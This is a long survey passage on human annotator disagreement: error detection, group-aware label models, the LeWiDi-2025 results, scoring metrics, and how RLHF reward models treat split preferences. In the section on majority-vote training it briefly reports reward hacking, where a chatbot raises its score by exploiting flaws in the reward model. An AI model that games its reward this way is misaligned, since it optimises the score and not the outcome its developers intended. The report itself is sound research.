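Datamaps trains a small language model on the labels and flags the ones that are hard for the model to learn. It did only moderately better than chance. GPT-4 did much better and almost matched the other annotators on the top 100. Both GPT models are old, so the table probably understates what current models can do.

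Counting votes does well for such a simple method, but the definition of error favours it. Annotators withdrew about 11% of their reasons. If they did so independently, a label with one supporter would have an 11% chance of being an error, but a label with two would have only about a 1% chance, because both people would have to withdraw. A legitimate minority view also gets few votes, so counting votes can mistake it for an error. For the GPT models and the methods based on people's votes or judgements, nearly all the false alarms in the top 100 were valid labels on items with more than one valid label.

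Ranking labels by votes from the four annotators and using Datamaps to break ties gave the best result, raising average precision to 50.4%. This ranking might be useful for choosing labels to recheck, but deleting the top 100 labels would still remove many defensible ones.

### The definition of error changes the answer

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a label as depending on the item's difficulty, the annotator's general habits, the annotator's own interpretation of that item, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. They used VariErr to estimate how much of the variation in labels comes from each source. If each annotator labels each item only once, the data can't separate an unusual interpretation from a moment of tiredness, even with thousands of annotators and items, because both look like a single odd label.

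They fitted one model in which an error was any label that differed from the consensus, and another in which it was a label whose annotator later rejected their own reason for it. The table shows the standard deviation of the log odds of error between items and between annotators.

| Definition of error | Between items | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
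| Writer rejected own reason | 0.05 | 1.19 |

Whether the annotations seem to vary mainly because of the items or the annotators thus depends on the definition used. The effect of ambiguity also reversed between the two definitions. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, but only 0.68 times the odds of an annotator rejecting their own reason. The ninefold increase is partly circular, since Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns.

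Chew and colleagues also modelled who accepted whose reasons. Annotators differed in how readily they accepted reasons (1.08), and items differed in how acceptable their reasons were (0.97). Some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasons more than these differences would predict (0.48). The researchers conclude that VariErr is more consistent with individual interpretations than with a single shared truth.

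I don't think their numbers support such a clear verdict.

Chew and colleagues' test for individual interpretations requires differences between writers and between pairs to be much larger than differences between items, but they were smaller. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may accept each other's reasons because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples, rather than because they share a legitimate point of view.

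### Giving each group its own true label

Most existing datasets have neither repeat labels nor reasons, but some record who the annotators are. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, use this information to separate careless labels from differences between groups. Their model extends MACE and assumes that labels arise as follows:

1. Each group has its own true label for each item. Groups may share a label or have different ones.
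2. Each time an annotator labels an item, they either copy their group's true label or guess. The probability that they copy it is their competence.
3. When they guess, they choose according to personal habit, regardless of the item.

The program takes the labels and each annotator's group as input, and jointly estimates each group's true labels and each annotator's competence. It gives a low competence score to annotators who often disagree with their own group, but not to those who disagree only with other groups.

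Suppose three annotators from group A label a comment "not toxic" and two from group B label it "toxic". Each has a competence of 0.8, meaning they know their group's true label 80% of the time and otherwise guess evenly between the two labels, so each gives their group's true label 90% of the time. A model with one true label for both groups would give "not toxic" a probability of 90%. NUTMEG, which estimates a true label for each group, gives "not toxic" a probability of 99.9% for group A and "toxic" a probability of 98.8% for group B.

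If only one person from group B had labelled the comment, and we already knew that person's competence, the probability of "toxic" for that group would be 90%. In practice, NUTMEG has to estimate competence from how often the person agrees with the rest of group B on other items.

#### Results

Ivey and colleagues first simulated 150 annotators, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. Each of 500 items had two possible labels and received five annotations. As the groups disagreed on more items, models that assume a single true label became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups. NUTMEG's competence scores correlated at 0.81 with annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE's.

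The simulation matched NUTMEG's assumptions, since everyone in a group had the same view and careless annotators guessed at random. Even so, when the groups very rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, because stray labels looked like differences of opinion.

Estimating a small group's labels accurately takes many more annotations. When 30% of annotators were in the minority, five annotations per item gave 92% accuracy for the minority's labels. When 10% were, accuracy was lower even with 15 annotations per item. If annotators are assigned at random, about 59% of items with five annotations will have none from a group that makes up 10% of the pool. NUTMEG can fill such gaps using similar items, but recruiting more people from the group would be more reliable.

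The researchers also tried NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. They trained classifiers on NUTMEG's labels and compared the predictions with the labels of new annotators from each group. For politeness, these labels led to better predictions than majority votes, MACE's labels or the original annotations. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, which Ivey and colleagues attribute to the groups not differing systematically.

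#### What if the groups are wrong?

NUTMEG can preserve a disagreement only if it is between the groups that the user supplies. Suppose six of ten annotators call quoted insults toxic and four don't, but the user divides them by age into two groups of five. If each age group contains three who call the insults toxic and two who don't, NUTMEG will probably infer "toxic" for both groups. It will also lower its competence estimates for the four dissenters, just as MACE would.

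If one age group instead splits 4 to 1 and the other 2 to 3, the model will probably infer opposite labels for the two groups. The disagreement will then appear to be between age groups, when it is really between two camps that each include people of both ages. Adding many more annotators would make such a chance split less likely, but wouldn't allow the model to recover the two camps.

Even when the groups are drawn correctly, agreement within a group doesn't show that its label is legitimate. If everyone in a group misreads the same word, NUTMEG will treat the resulting label as that group's true label.

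Users can check whether their groups are informative by shuffling annotators among them, as Orlikowski and colleagues did, and comparing predictions on new labels. Ivey and colleagues suggest inferring the groups from how people label instead, but people who make the same mistake could look like a group with its own point of view.

### Modelling the task, annotator and item together

According to Xu and Jurgens, combining all three sources in one model is still an open problem. They list NUTMEG among the models that model more than the annotators, but it gives each annotator one competence score for all items and has no parameter for the instructions. It therefore wouldn't show that a vague guideline had caused a disagreement.

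A fuller model would need the kind of data described earlier, in which the same people label the same items under several designs. Each person would also need to label an item several times under the same design. Otherwise, the data wouldn't show whether Ben always reads a particular joke as an insult or did so only once.

Current datasets rarely provide all of this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes four datasets from a recent competition on predicting disagreement. All four identify individual annotators and give their age and gender, and two include written reasons. The competition used only the first round of annotation from one of those two, VariErr, so the systems couldn't learn which labels people later withdrew.

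Collecting suitable data need not be very expensive. If 20 people labelled 200 comments twice under each of two designs, they would produce 16,000 labels, far fewer than the 464,500 new labels in ChaosNLI. The project could also include clear-cut comments to measure carelessness, and ask annotators to give reasons for their labels on contested comments. Giving reasons takes more time, though. VariErr's annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

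Testing different instructions on the same people is harder, because they can't forget a detailed guideline once they have read it. The project could randomly assign people to start with either the short or the detailed instructions, and compare the two groups before anyone switches. This would show how the detailed guideline changes each comment's labels on average, but not how a particular person who had read it would have labelled the comment without it.

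## How well do current systems predict human disagreement?

Few projects can afford repeat labels, written reasons and several sets of instructions for every item. If a system could predict how people would split on a new comment, even without identifying the reasons, projects could use it to decide which items need more annotators, or moderators could use it to decide which posts to check themselves. Researchers have tried this with small neural networks and with large language models. How well these systems appear to perform depends partly on how they are scored.

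### How to score a prediction

The most common score is accuracy on the majority label. Suppose five annotators split 3 to 2 in favour of calling a comment toxic, so its soft label is 0.6. The table shows how four predictions would score on this comment.

| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Majority label | Manhattan distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | right | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | right | 0.10 | 0.68 |
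| 0.45 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.70 | 1.23 |

If 60% of annotators answer yes, accuracy counts a predicted probability of 0.95 for yes as right and 0.45 as wrong, although 0.45 is closer to how people voted. A small panel's majority can also differ by chance from the population's, so a model that correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split in the population can count as wrong.

Changing how systems are scored can change which one wins. *What Majority Labels Hide* gives the example of EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexism in tweets, in which six annotators labelled each tweet. The team that came first on majority labels came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored systems against the distribution of labels.

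Two models can also have similar majority-label scores but make opposite mistakes. In the same paper's own test on Arabic comments, GPT-5.6 Terra and several smaller fine-tuned models had fairly close F1 scores. But GPT-5.6 Terra labelled too many comments sexist, including religious advice about modesty, while the smaller models missed sexism that was only implied. Errors were more common on comments that annotators had disagreed about.

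#### Manhattan and Wasserstein distance

*Manhattan distance* compares the whole predicted distribution with the soft label:

D = Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k and qₖ is the predicted probability of that label. For the last prediction in the table, D is |0.6 − 0.95| + |0.4 − 0.05| = 0.7. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

On a rating scale, Manhattan distance ignores how far apart the ratings are. In an example from Leonardelli and colleagues, four annotators rate the sarcasm of a reply from 1 to 6. Two choose 1, one chooses 2 and one chooses 3. A model that puts all its probability on 4 has a Manhattan distance of 2, and so does a model that puts it all on 6.

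*Wasserstein distance* measures how far the probability would have to move to match the votes. For the model that predicted 4, half the probability has to move three points, a quarter two points and a quarter one point, for a total of 2.25. The total for the model that predicted 6 is 4.25.

Predictions of individual annotators' labels are simpler to score. The error rate is the share of labels that the system gets wrong. For ratings on a scale, researchers can instead divide the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings by the range of the scale.

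#### Problems with the measures

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training on soft labels, but it is awkward as a score because a poor prediction for an undisputed comment can score better than a perfect one for a disputed comment. In the table, the perfect prediction gets 0.67 instead of 0. If all five annotators had called the comment toxic, a prediction of 0.6 would have scored 0.51.

Cross-entropy can also penalize equally large errors differently. If the soft label is 0.8, predictions of 0.61 and 0.99 are both off by 0.19, but their penalties are 0.58 and 0.93. This may suit someone who mainly wants to discourage overconfidence. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit yes-or-no labels better. Rizzi and colleagues also warned that none of the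 measures they studied was entirely fair with more than two labels.

Manhattan distance has a flaw of its own when panels are small. Suppose 10% of people would call a comment toxic. Most panels of five will include none of them. Averaged over many panels, predicting 0 gives a Manhattan distance of 0.20, while predicting the true share, 0.1, gives a worse distance of 0.24. A model can therefore score better by ignoring small minorities. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, and neither does the soft Brier score in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), which adds up squared differences instead of absolute ones.

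*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) also notes that a model that predicts about 0.5 for everything will score well on contested items, because their soft labels are also near 0.5. The paper therefore adds a check of whether the model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most. A model could pass this check and still get the shares wrong, so researchers need both kinds of measure.

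### LeWiDi-2025

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions that began in 2021. The third edition, in 2025, used four datasets, and fifteen teams submitted predictions.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Possible labels | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | whether a reply on social media is ironic (nine languages) | yes or no | 18,778 | 506 |
| Sarcasm | how sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
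| Paraphrase | whether two questions mean the same | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| Inference | whether one sentence follows from another | one or more of three labels | 500 | 4 |

The inference data comes from VariErr's first round. Teams predicted each item's soft label in one task and the label a particular annotator had given in the other. The organisers compared the results with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label or distribution in the training data.

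*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both tasks, and *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up. A third team, twinhter, used a much smaller model based on BERT. Lower scores in the table are better.

| Task | Dataset | Measure | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | Irony | error rate | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
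| Individual labels | Sarcasm | scaled distance | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Individual labels | Paraphrase | scaled distance | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Individual labels | Inference | error rate | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
| Soft labels | Irony | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Soft labels | Sarcasm | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Soft labels | Paraphrase | Wasserstein | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
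| Soft labels | Inference | Manhattan | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |

Irony was the hardest dataset to improve on. Opt-ICL predicted 71.1% of the individual labels correctly and the baseline 68.4%. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. The gain was larger on sarcasm, where Opt-ICL's predictions were off by about 0.8 points on the six-point scale and the baseline's by about 1.2.

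No model could eliminate all of the remaining error. Abercrombie and colleagues found that people repeat their own labels only about 74% of the time on contested items, so nobody could predict such labels perfectly. Soft-label predictions have a similar limit. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, a model that predicts exactly 30% will still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.35 from the votes of five annotators, which is about the number per reply in the irony data. The limit for the whole dataset is probably lower, since many replies are less contested, but Opt-ICL's 0.42 may be closer to it than it appears.

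#### How the winning system worked

Opt-ICL uses *in-context learning*, the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The prompt describes the task, gives the annotator's demographic details, lists as many of that person's past labels as fit (on average 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm), and ends with the new item. The model assigns a probability to each possible label, and the system averages these probabilities over the item's annotators to predict the soft label.

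The underlying model was the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Sorensen and Choi first trained it on more than 40 datasets that involve human variation or uncertainty, then on prompts made from the competition's training data. They later removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The table gives the scores for individual labels.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
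|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| One past label per annotator | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No training on the competition's data | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| Gemma 3 12B without either training stage | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B without either training stage | 0.312 | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

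Annotators' past labels improved predictions on every dataset. Demographics made a small but significant difference only on irony, in line with Orlikowski and colleagues' results. But on sarcasm, the version with a single past label kept about two thirds of the full system's improvement over the baseline, so much of that improvement came from learning how people in general rate sarcasm.

Without training on the competition's data, the system only matched the baseline on irony. A model more than twice as large didn't make up for the lack of training. The apparent gains from less training on the inference data were not significant, because that test had only 50 items.

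The McMaster team did find demographics useful. Leonardelli and colleagues report that it added them to RoBERTa, another small language model, and saw the largest gains from nationality and ethnicity. Demographics may have helped this team because its system had no past labels in its prompt to learn from. However, the system did not significantly beat the baseline on individual irony labels.

#### Imitating particular annotators

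Ignatev and colleagues showed GPT-4o ten past labels from each annotator, with no extra training. In the paraphrase data, one annotator gave a rating of 0 much more often than the others. The tested models also tended to predict 0 more often for that annotator, and they never predicted it for two annotators who rarely used it.

The models did worse on items that look simple, and tended to predict unanimous agreement even when these items had divided annotators. Ignatev and colleagues give the example of an exchange in which someone recalls that people could once live for a day on a few small coins, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half the annotators called the reply ironic.

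The choice of model also mattered. On individual irony labels, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B had error rates of 0.375 to 0.399, well above the baseline's 0.316. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to weak support for some of the nine languages.

#### When small models won

On the paraphrase and inference data, twinhter predicted individual labels better than either system built on a large language model. It trained on each annotator's label separately, pairing the text with information about the annotator. There were only four annotators, and each had labelled hundreds of training items, so even a small network had enough examples to learn their habits. The labels also came with written reasons, which the organisers credit for part of the leading systems' success. The result may not hold for datasets without reasons, and each test set had only 50 items.

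A small model also did as well as Opt-ICL on soft labels for irony. The PromotionGo team trained a multilingual network to minimise Manhattan distance directly, and translated texts back and forth to create extra training data. The network scored 0.428 and Opt-ICL scored 0.422, which is not a significant difference. But not every small network did well. An extended version of DisCo, which combines item and annotator vectors, scored worse than the baseline in both tasks on all three datasets it was entered for.

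These results don't show how well a system would predict a new annotator's labels, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. In-context learning could be convenient for new annotators, since a user can add their first few labels to the prompt without retraining the model. But it takes a lot of computing time. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor to predict the 18,693 irony labels in the test set.

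### Do reasoning models predict disagreement better?

LeWiDi's systems had past labels from every annotator, which most projects don't have. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict disagreement from the annotation guidelines, either alone or with five examples. They tested 60 set-ups, covering every combination of five model sizes, three approaches to reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of obtaining a prediction. Of the five datasets they used, one was about hate speech, three were about emotions and one was about which chatbot response is more helpful.

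#### Asking for a percentage

Researchers can ask a model what percentage of annotators would choose a label, or ask it ten times for the most likely label and count the answers. On items that strongly divided people, asking for a percentage gave the closer prediction in 98% of comparisons. Asking repeatedly was usually better at predicting the majority label.

Part of this gap arises because the prompt asks for the most likely label. A model that correctly expects 60% of annotators to choose "toxic" should give that answer every time, so ten sampled answers will suggest complete agreement. Sampling might reproduce the split better if the prompt asked the model to answer as one randomly chosen annotator.

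#### Training on problems with one right answer

Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 models with chat models built from the same base models. Developers train reasoning models like R1 largely on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics and coding. On items where between a third and half of the annotators dissented, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the chat models in only 9 of 50 comparisons.

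Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step before answering improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons on the same items. Reasoning itself therefore doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's response was based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while DeepSeek-V3's took people's different backgrounds into account. Making the reasoning models reason for longer rarely improved their predictions.

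But the test on contested items favours predictions near 50%. Guessing 50% for every item in this subset would never be more than 17 percentage points off. The language models did worse, with average errors between 19 and 29 points.

On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agree, the reasoning models' percentages were closer to the human ones than the chat models' were in 62% of comparisons. The reasoning models were no better at identifying which items people disagreed about. They did better in only 40% of those comparisons, and the difference was not significant. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim that reasoning models are less likely to predict an even split when one exists.

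#### Small models with human labels

Ni and colleagues also trained two small networks on thousands of items with several human labels each. On four of the five datasets, the better network's predicted disagreement correlated more strongly with people's actual disagreement than the best language model's did. For hate speech, the correlation was 0.55 for the network and 0.46 for the language model.

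The chatbot data was the exception. One of the networks, ModernBERT, had the lowest error of any model on contested pairs of responses, at 9 percentage points. But on random pairs, its predicted disagreement had a correlation of just 0.003 with people's actual disagreement. It had probably learned to predict a fairly even split for most pairs. The best language model's correlation was also weak, at 0.23.

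### What reasoning changes

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how a model's predictions change as it reasons. They gave seven open reasoning models items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, and recorded the probability of each answer before and after the models wrote out their reasoning. They compared these probabilities with the distribution of human labels using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

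Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the votes in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, but the gains were modest. On the SNLI items, for example, Qwen3's divergence fell from 0.144 to 0.119, and its accuracy on the majority label rose from 67% to 78%. On the MultiNLI items, its accuracy fell even though its probabilities moved closer to the votes.

Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that other models had written. On the MultiNLI items, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence. The choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in divergence. If the reasoning leads to "neutral", almost any model will rank "neutral" first, but how much probability it assigns to the other two labels depends mostly on the model.

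These results are compatible with Ni and colleagues' findings. Chen and colleagues compared reasoning models' predictions before and after reasoning, whereas Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models that had received different training. A reasoning model can predict how annotators split better after reasoning and still do worse than a chat model. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to track the relative likelihood of several answers while they reason, since ordinary reasoning tends to settle on one.

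### Evidence from newer models

More capable models have since replaced those in LeWiDi-2025 and both reasoning studies. Several 2026 papers examine whether models are less certain when people disagree, and some test newer models.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), language models compared court opinions with dissents from the same cases. The less the three human annotators agreed on a question, the less certain the models were. For most models, the most common mismatch was answering "Unknown/Hard to Say" when an annotator chose a side. Ignatev and colleagues saw the reverse, false unanimity, though the models in the legal study had an explicit option not to choose.

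*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) grouped texts by how strongly a model's probabilities favoured one label. In BABE, a collection of news sentences labelled for media bias, people agreed more on the sentences where the probabilities from Claude Sonnet 5 and another model, Luna, favoured one label more strongly. The relationship was weaker and less regular for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, and also varied in strength between datasets.

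Uncertainty can also show up as disagreement between models. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The models' majority vote matched the experts less often when the three models disagreed. Prompting models to imitate individual experts, using the experts' own writing, produced relatively little variation, while models from different companies varied much more. A project could use disagreement between models to choose items for experts to review, but people don't necessarily disagree about the items that models get wrong.

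Some models' uncertainty does not track human disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured how much models' labels changed with the wording of the prompt. For several small open models, the labels changed more on texts that human coders disagreed about, but Mistral's changed less on those texts. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title.

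A model that is less certain about contested items can help decide which ones need more annotators, but it has passed an easier test than LeWiDi's. If people split 90 to 10 on one comment and 60 to 40 on another, a model that gives the majority labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95 has ranked the comments correctly but badly underestimated both minorities. It also hasn't predicted who would dissent. These newer results make language models more promising for flagging disagreement, but they don't show that a model's probabilities can replace a panel's votes.

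## What does a standard reward model do with split preferences?

Developers who tune chatbots on human preferences need a score for each response, so that they can train the chatbot to write higher-scoring responses. They don't usually need to predict how a panel would split. The scores come from a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Researchers call the whole procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

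### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot responses. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer.

A reward model reads the question together with one response and outputs a number, r. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

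P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This difference is the *reward gap*. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the choices:

L = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.05. If it scores the rejected response 3 points higher, the loss is 3.05. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores can rank responses but can't show whether any of them is good.

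The chatbot then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm usually maximises the average reward minus τ times the chatbot's divergence from its original behaviour. The divergence penalty makes the chatbot less likely to produce odd text that scores highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

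### One scale for everyone

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, regardless of who is judging. It therefore assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality and disagree only because their choices are noisy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators as one way real preferences violate this assumption.

Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B. If the reward model learns from every vote, its loss is lowest when it predicts a 60% chance that an annotator chooses A, which requires A's reward to exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Taken literally, this means that everyone slightly prefers A but often chooses B anyway.

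Now suppose the gap is +3 for 60% of people and −3 for the other 40%. The share of votes for A is 0.6 × 0.9526 + 0.4 × 0.0474 = 0.5905, and the pooled gap is ln(0.5905/0.4095), or about 0.37. The reward model therefore represents this deep division in almost the same way as a mild preference that everyone shares.

People with no preference can also produce these votes if they have to choose. The table also includes a population in which 20% always choose A and everyone else picks at random.

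| Population | Votes for A | Pooled gap | People who would repeat their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers A | 60% | 0.41 | 52% |
| 60% strongly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B | 59% | 0.37 | 91% |
| 20% prefer A, 80% have no preference | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. As with other labels, repeat votes show how much of the disagreement lasts, and letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference. In general, researchers need both repeat votes and the option to decline.

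Even when the vote is narrow and the gap is small, the chatbot can end up producing one response far more often than the other. At the exact optimum of the training objective, the original odds of A against B are multiplied by e^(gap/τ). Suppose the two responses were equally likely before training. If τ is 1, the chatbot's choices will roughly match the votes. If τ is 0.1, it will write A rather than B more than 97% of the time in all three populations, so in the divided one, 40% of people will nearly always get the response they strongly dislike. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

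#### Differences that are hard to notice

A near-even vote can also mean that the better response is hard to recognise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the example of a response that is fluent but subtly misleading. Hurried annotators may miss the problem and split almost evenly, and a Bradley-Terry model will then score the two responses as nearly equal.

Xing also shows that uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A beats B by 55 votes to 45 and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by 80 to 20 because their difference is obvious. A wins both its comparisons but gets 110 votes in total to B's 125, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first.

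#### Training on majority votes

Many developers aggregate the votes before training, which widens the reward gap between the two responses. As with toxicity labels, majority votes from panels of five turn a 60% preference for one response into about 68%, so the gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry models on soft labels and on majority votes. Soft labels produced smaller gaps, as expected, but neither kind of label consistently produced a more accurate model. When trained on MultiPref, a set of chatbot comparisons, the majority-vote model scored higher on one benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%) and lower on another (57.1% against 59.3%).

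The researchers then used the reward models to train a small chatbot. When trained with the majority-vote model, the chatbot soon gave worse responses because of *reward hacking*, in which a chatbot raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. However, the researchers judged the responses using another reward model rather than people.

### How often do preferences diverge?

Zhang and colleagues examined individual votes from two datasets whose labels had previously been available only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, either calling one response slightly or significantly better or declaring a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a person's ratings of the two responses as that person's preference.

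A pair counted as *diverging* if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had reported only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000 pairs. In 15% of MultiPref test pairs and 12% of HelpSteer2 test pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. HelpSteer2's developers had left pairs with high disagreement out of their original release.

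Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail (verbosity) | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
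| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot says it can't do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed over whether 356 or 53 words was the better length for an answer. In HelpSteer2, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's strengths and the other imitated its command prompt, and the user could have wanted either.

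These shares come from only 50 pairs per dataset, which three of the researchers coded by hand. The 38% for verbosity in MultiPref therefore has a 95% interval of about 26% to 52%. The coders' agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, but their evidence about annotators' errors is weak. Their "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently, and no category covers careless clicks. They also inferred the causes from the texts, as Sandri and colleagues did with offensive tweets, and did not ask the annotators.

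### Do reward models notice the difference?

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, once on majority votes and once on every individual vote. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it favoured.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority votes | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority votes | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
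| Annotators agree on a preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators declare a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Preferences diverge | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Preferences diverge strongly | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models preferred one response almost as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, and on MultiPref sometimes slightly more strongly. Training on every vote made the models less confident about all kinds of pair, but hardly helped them distinguish pairs annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Using small reward gaps to flag the disagreements worked slightly worse than chance.

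The Bradley-Terry formula allows a model to give a score gap near 0 to any pair that splits people evenly, but these models hadn't learned which pairs those were. This is probably because reward models easily pick up large differences in length or format, which also tend to divide people. Reward models that output a distribution of scores were better at finding the pairs that divided people.

#### Language models as judges

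Developers also use language models as judges to decide which of two chatbots gave the better response. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner in 74% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73% of those on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57% of diverging pairs and 65% of those with agreement.

The judge also consistently scored some kinds of response higher than others where people disagreed. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help usually won, and those that flatly stated that the model could not comply usually lost. In a separate test on ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.9.

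A developer might reasonably want a chatbot to refuse when some users would find an answer unsafe, or to ask for clarification when a prompt is unclear. A judge like this would give the chatbot a lower score for either policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing chatbots mainly on prompts where people agree. Their study appeared in 2025, so its figures may not describe current judges.

### Votes without a settled preference

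A reward model treats every vote as evidence of a preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many votes express no settled preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people form a preference only when someone asks, and the wording of the question can change which preference they form.

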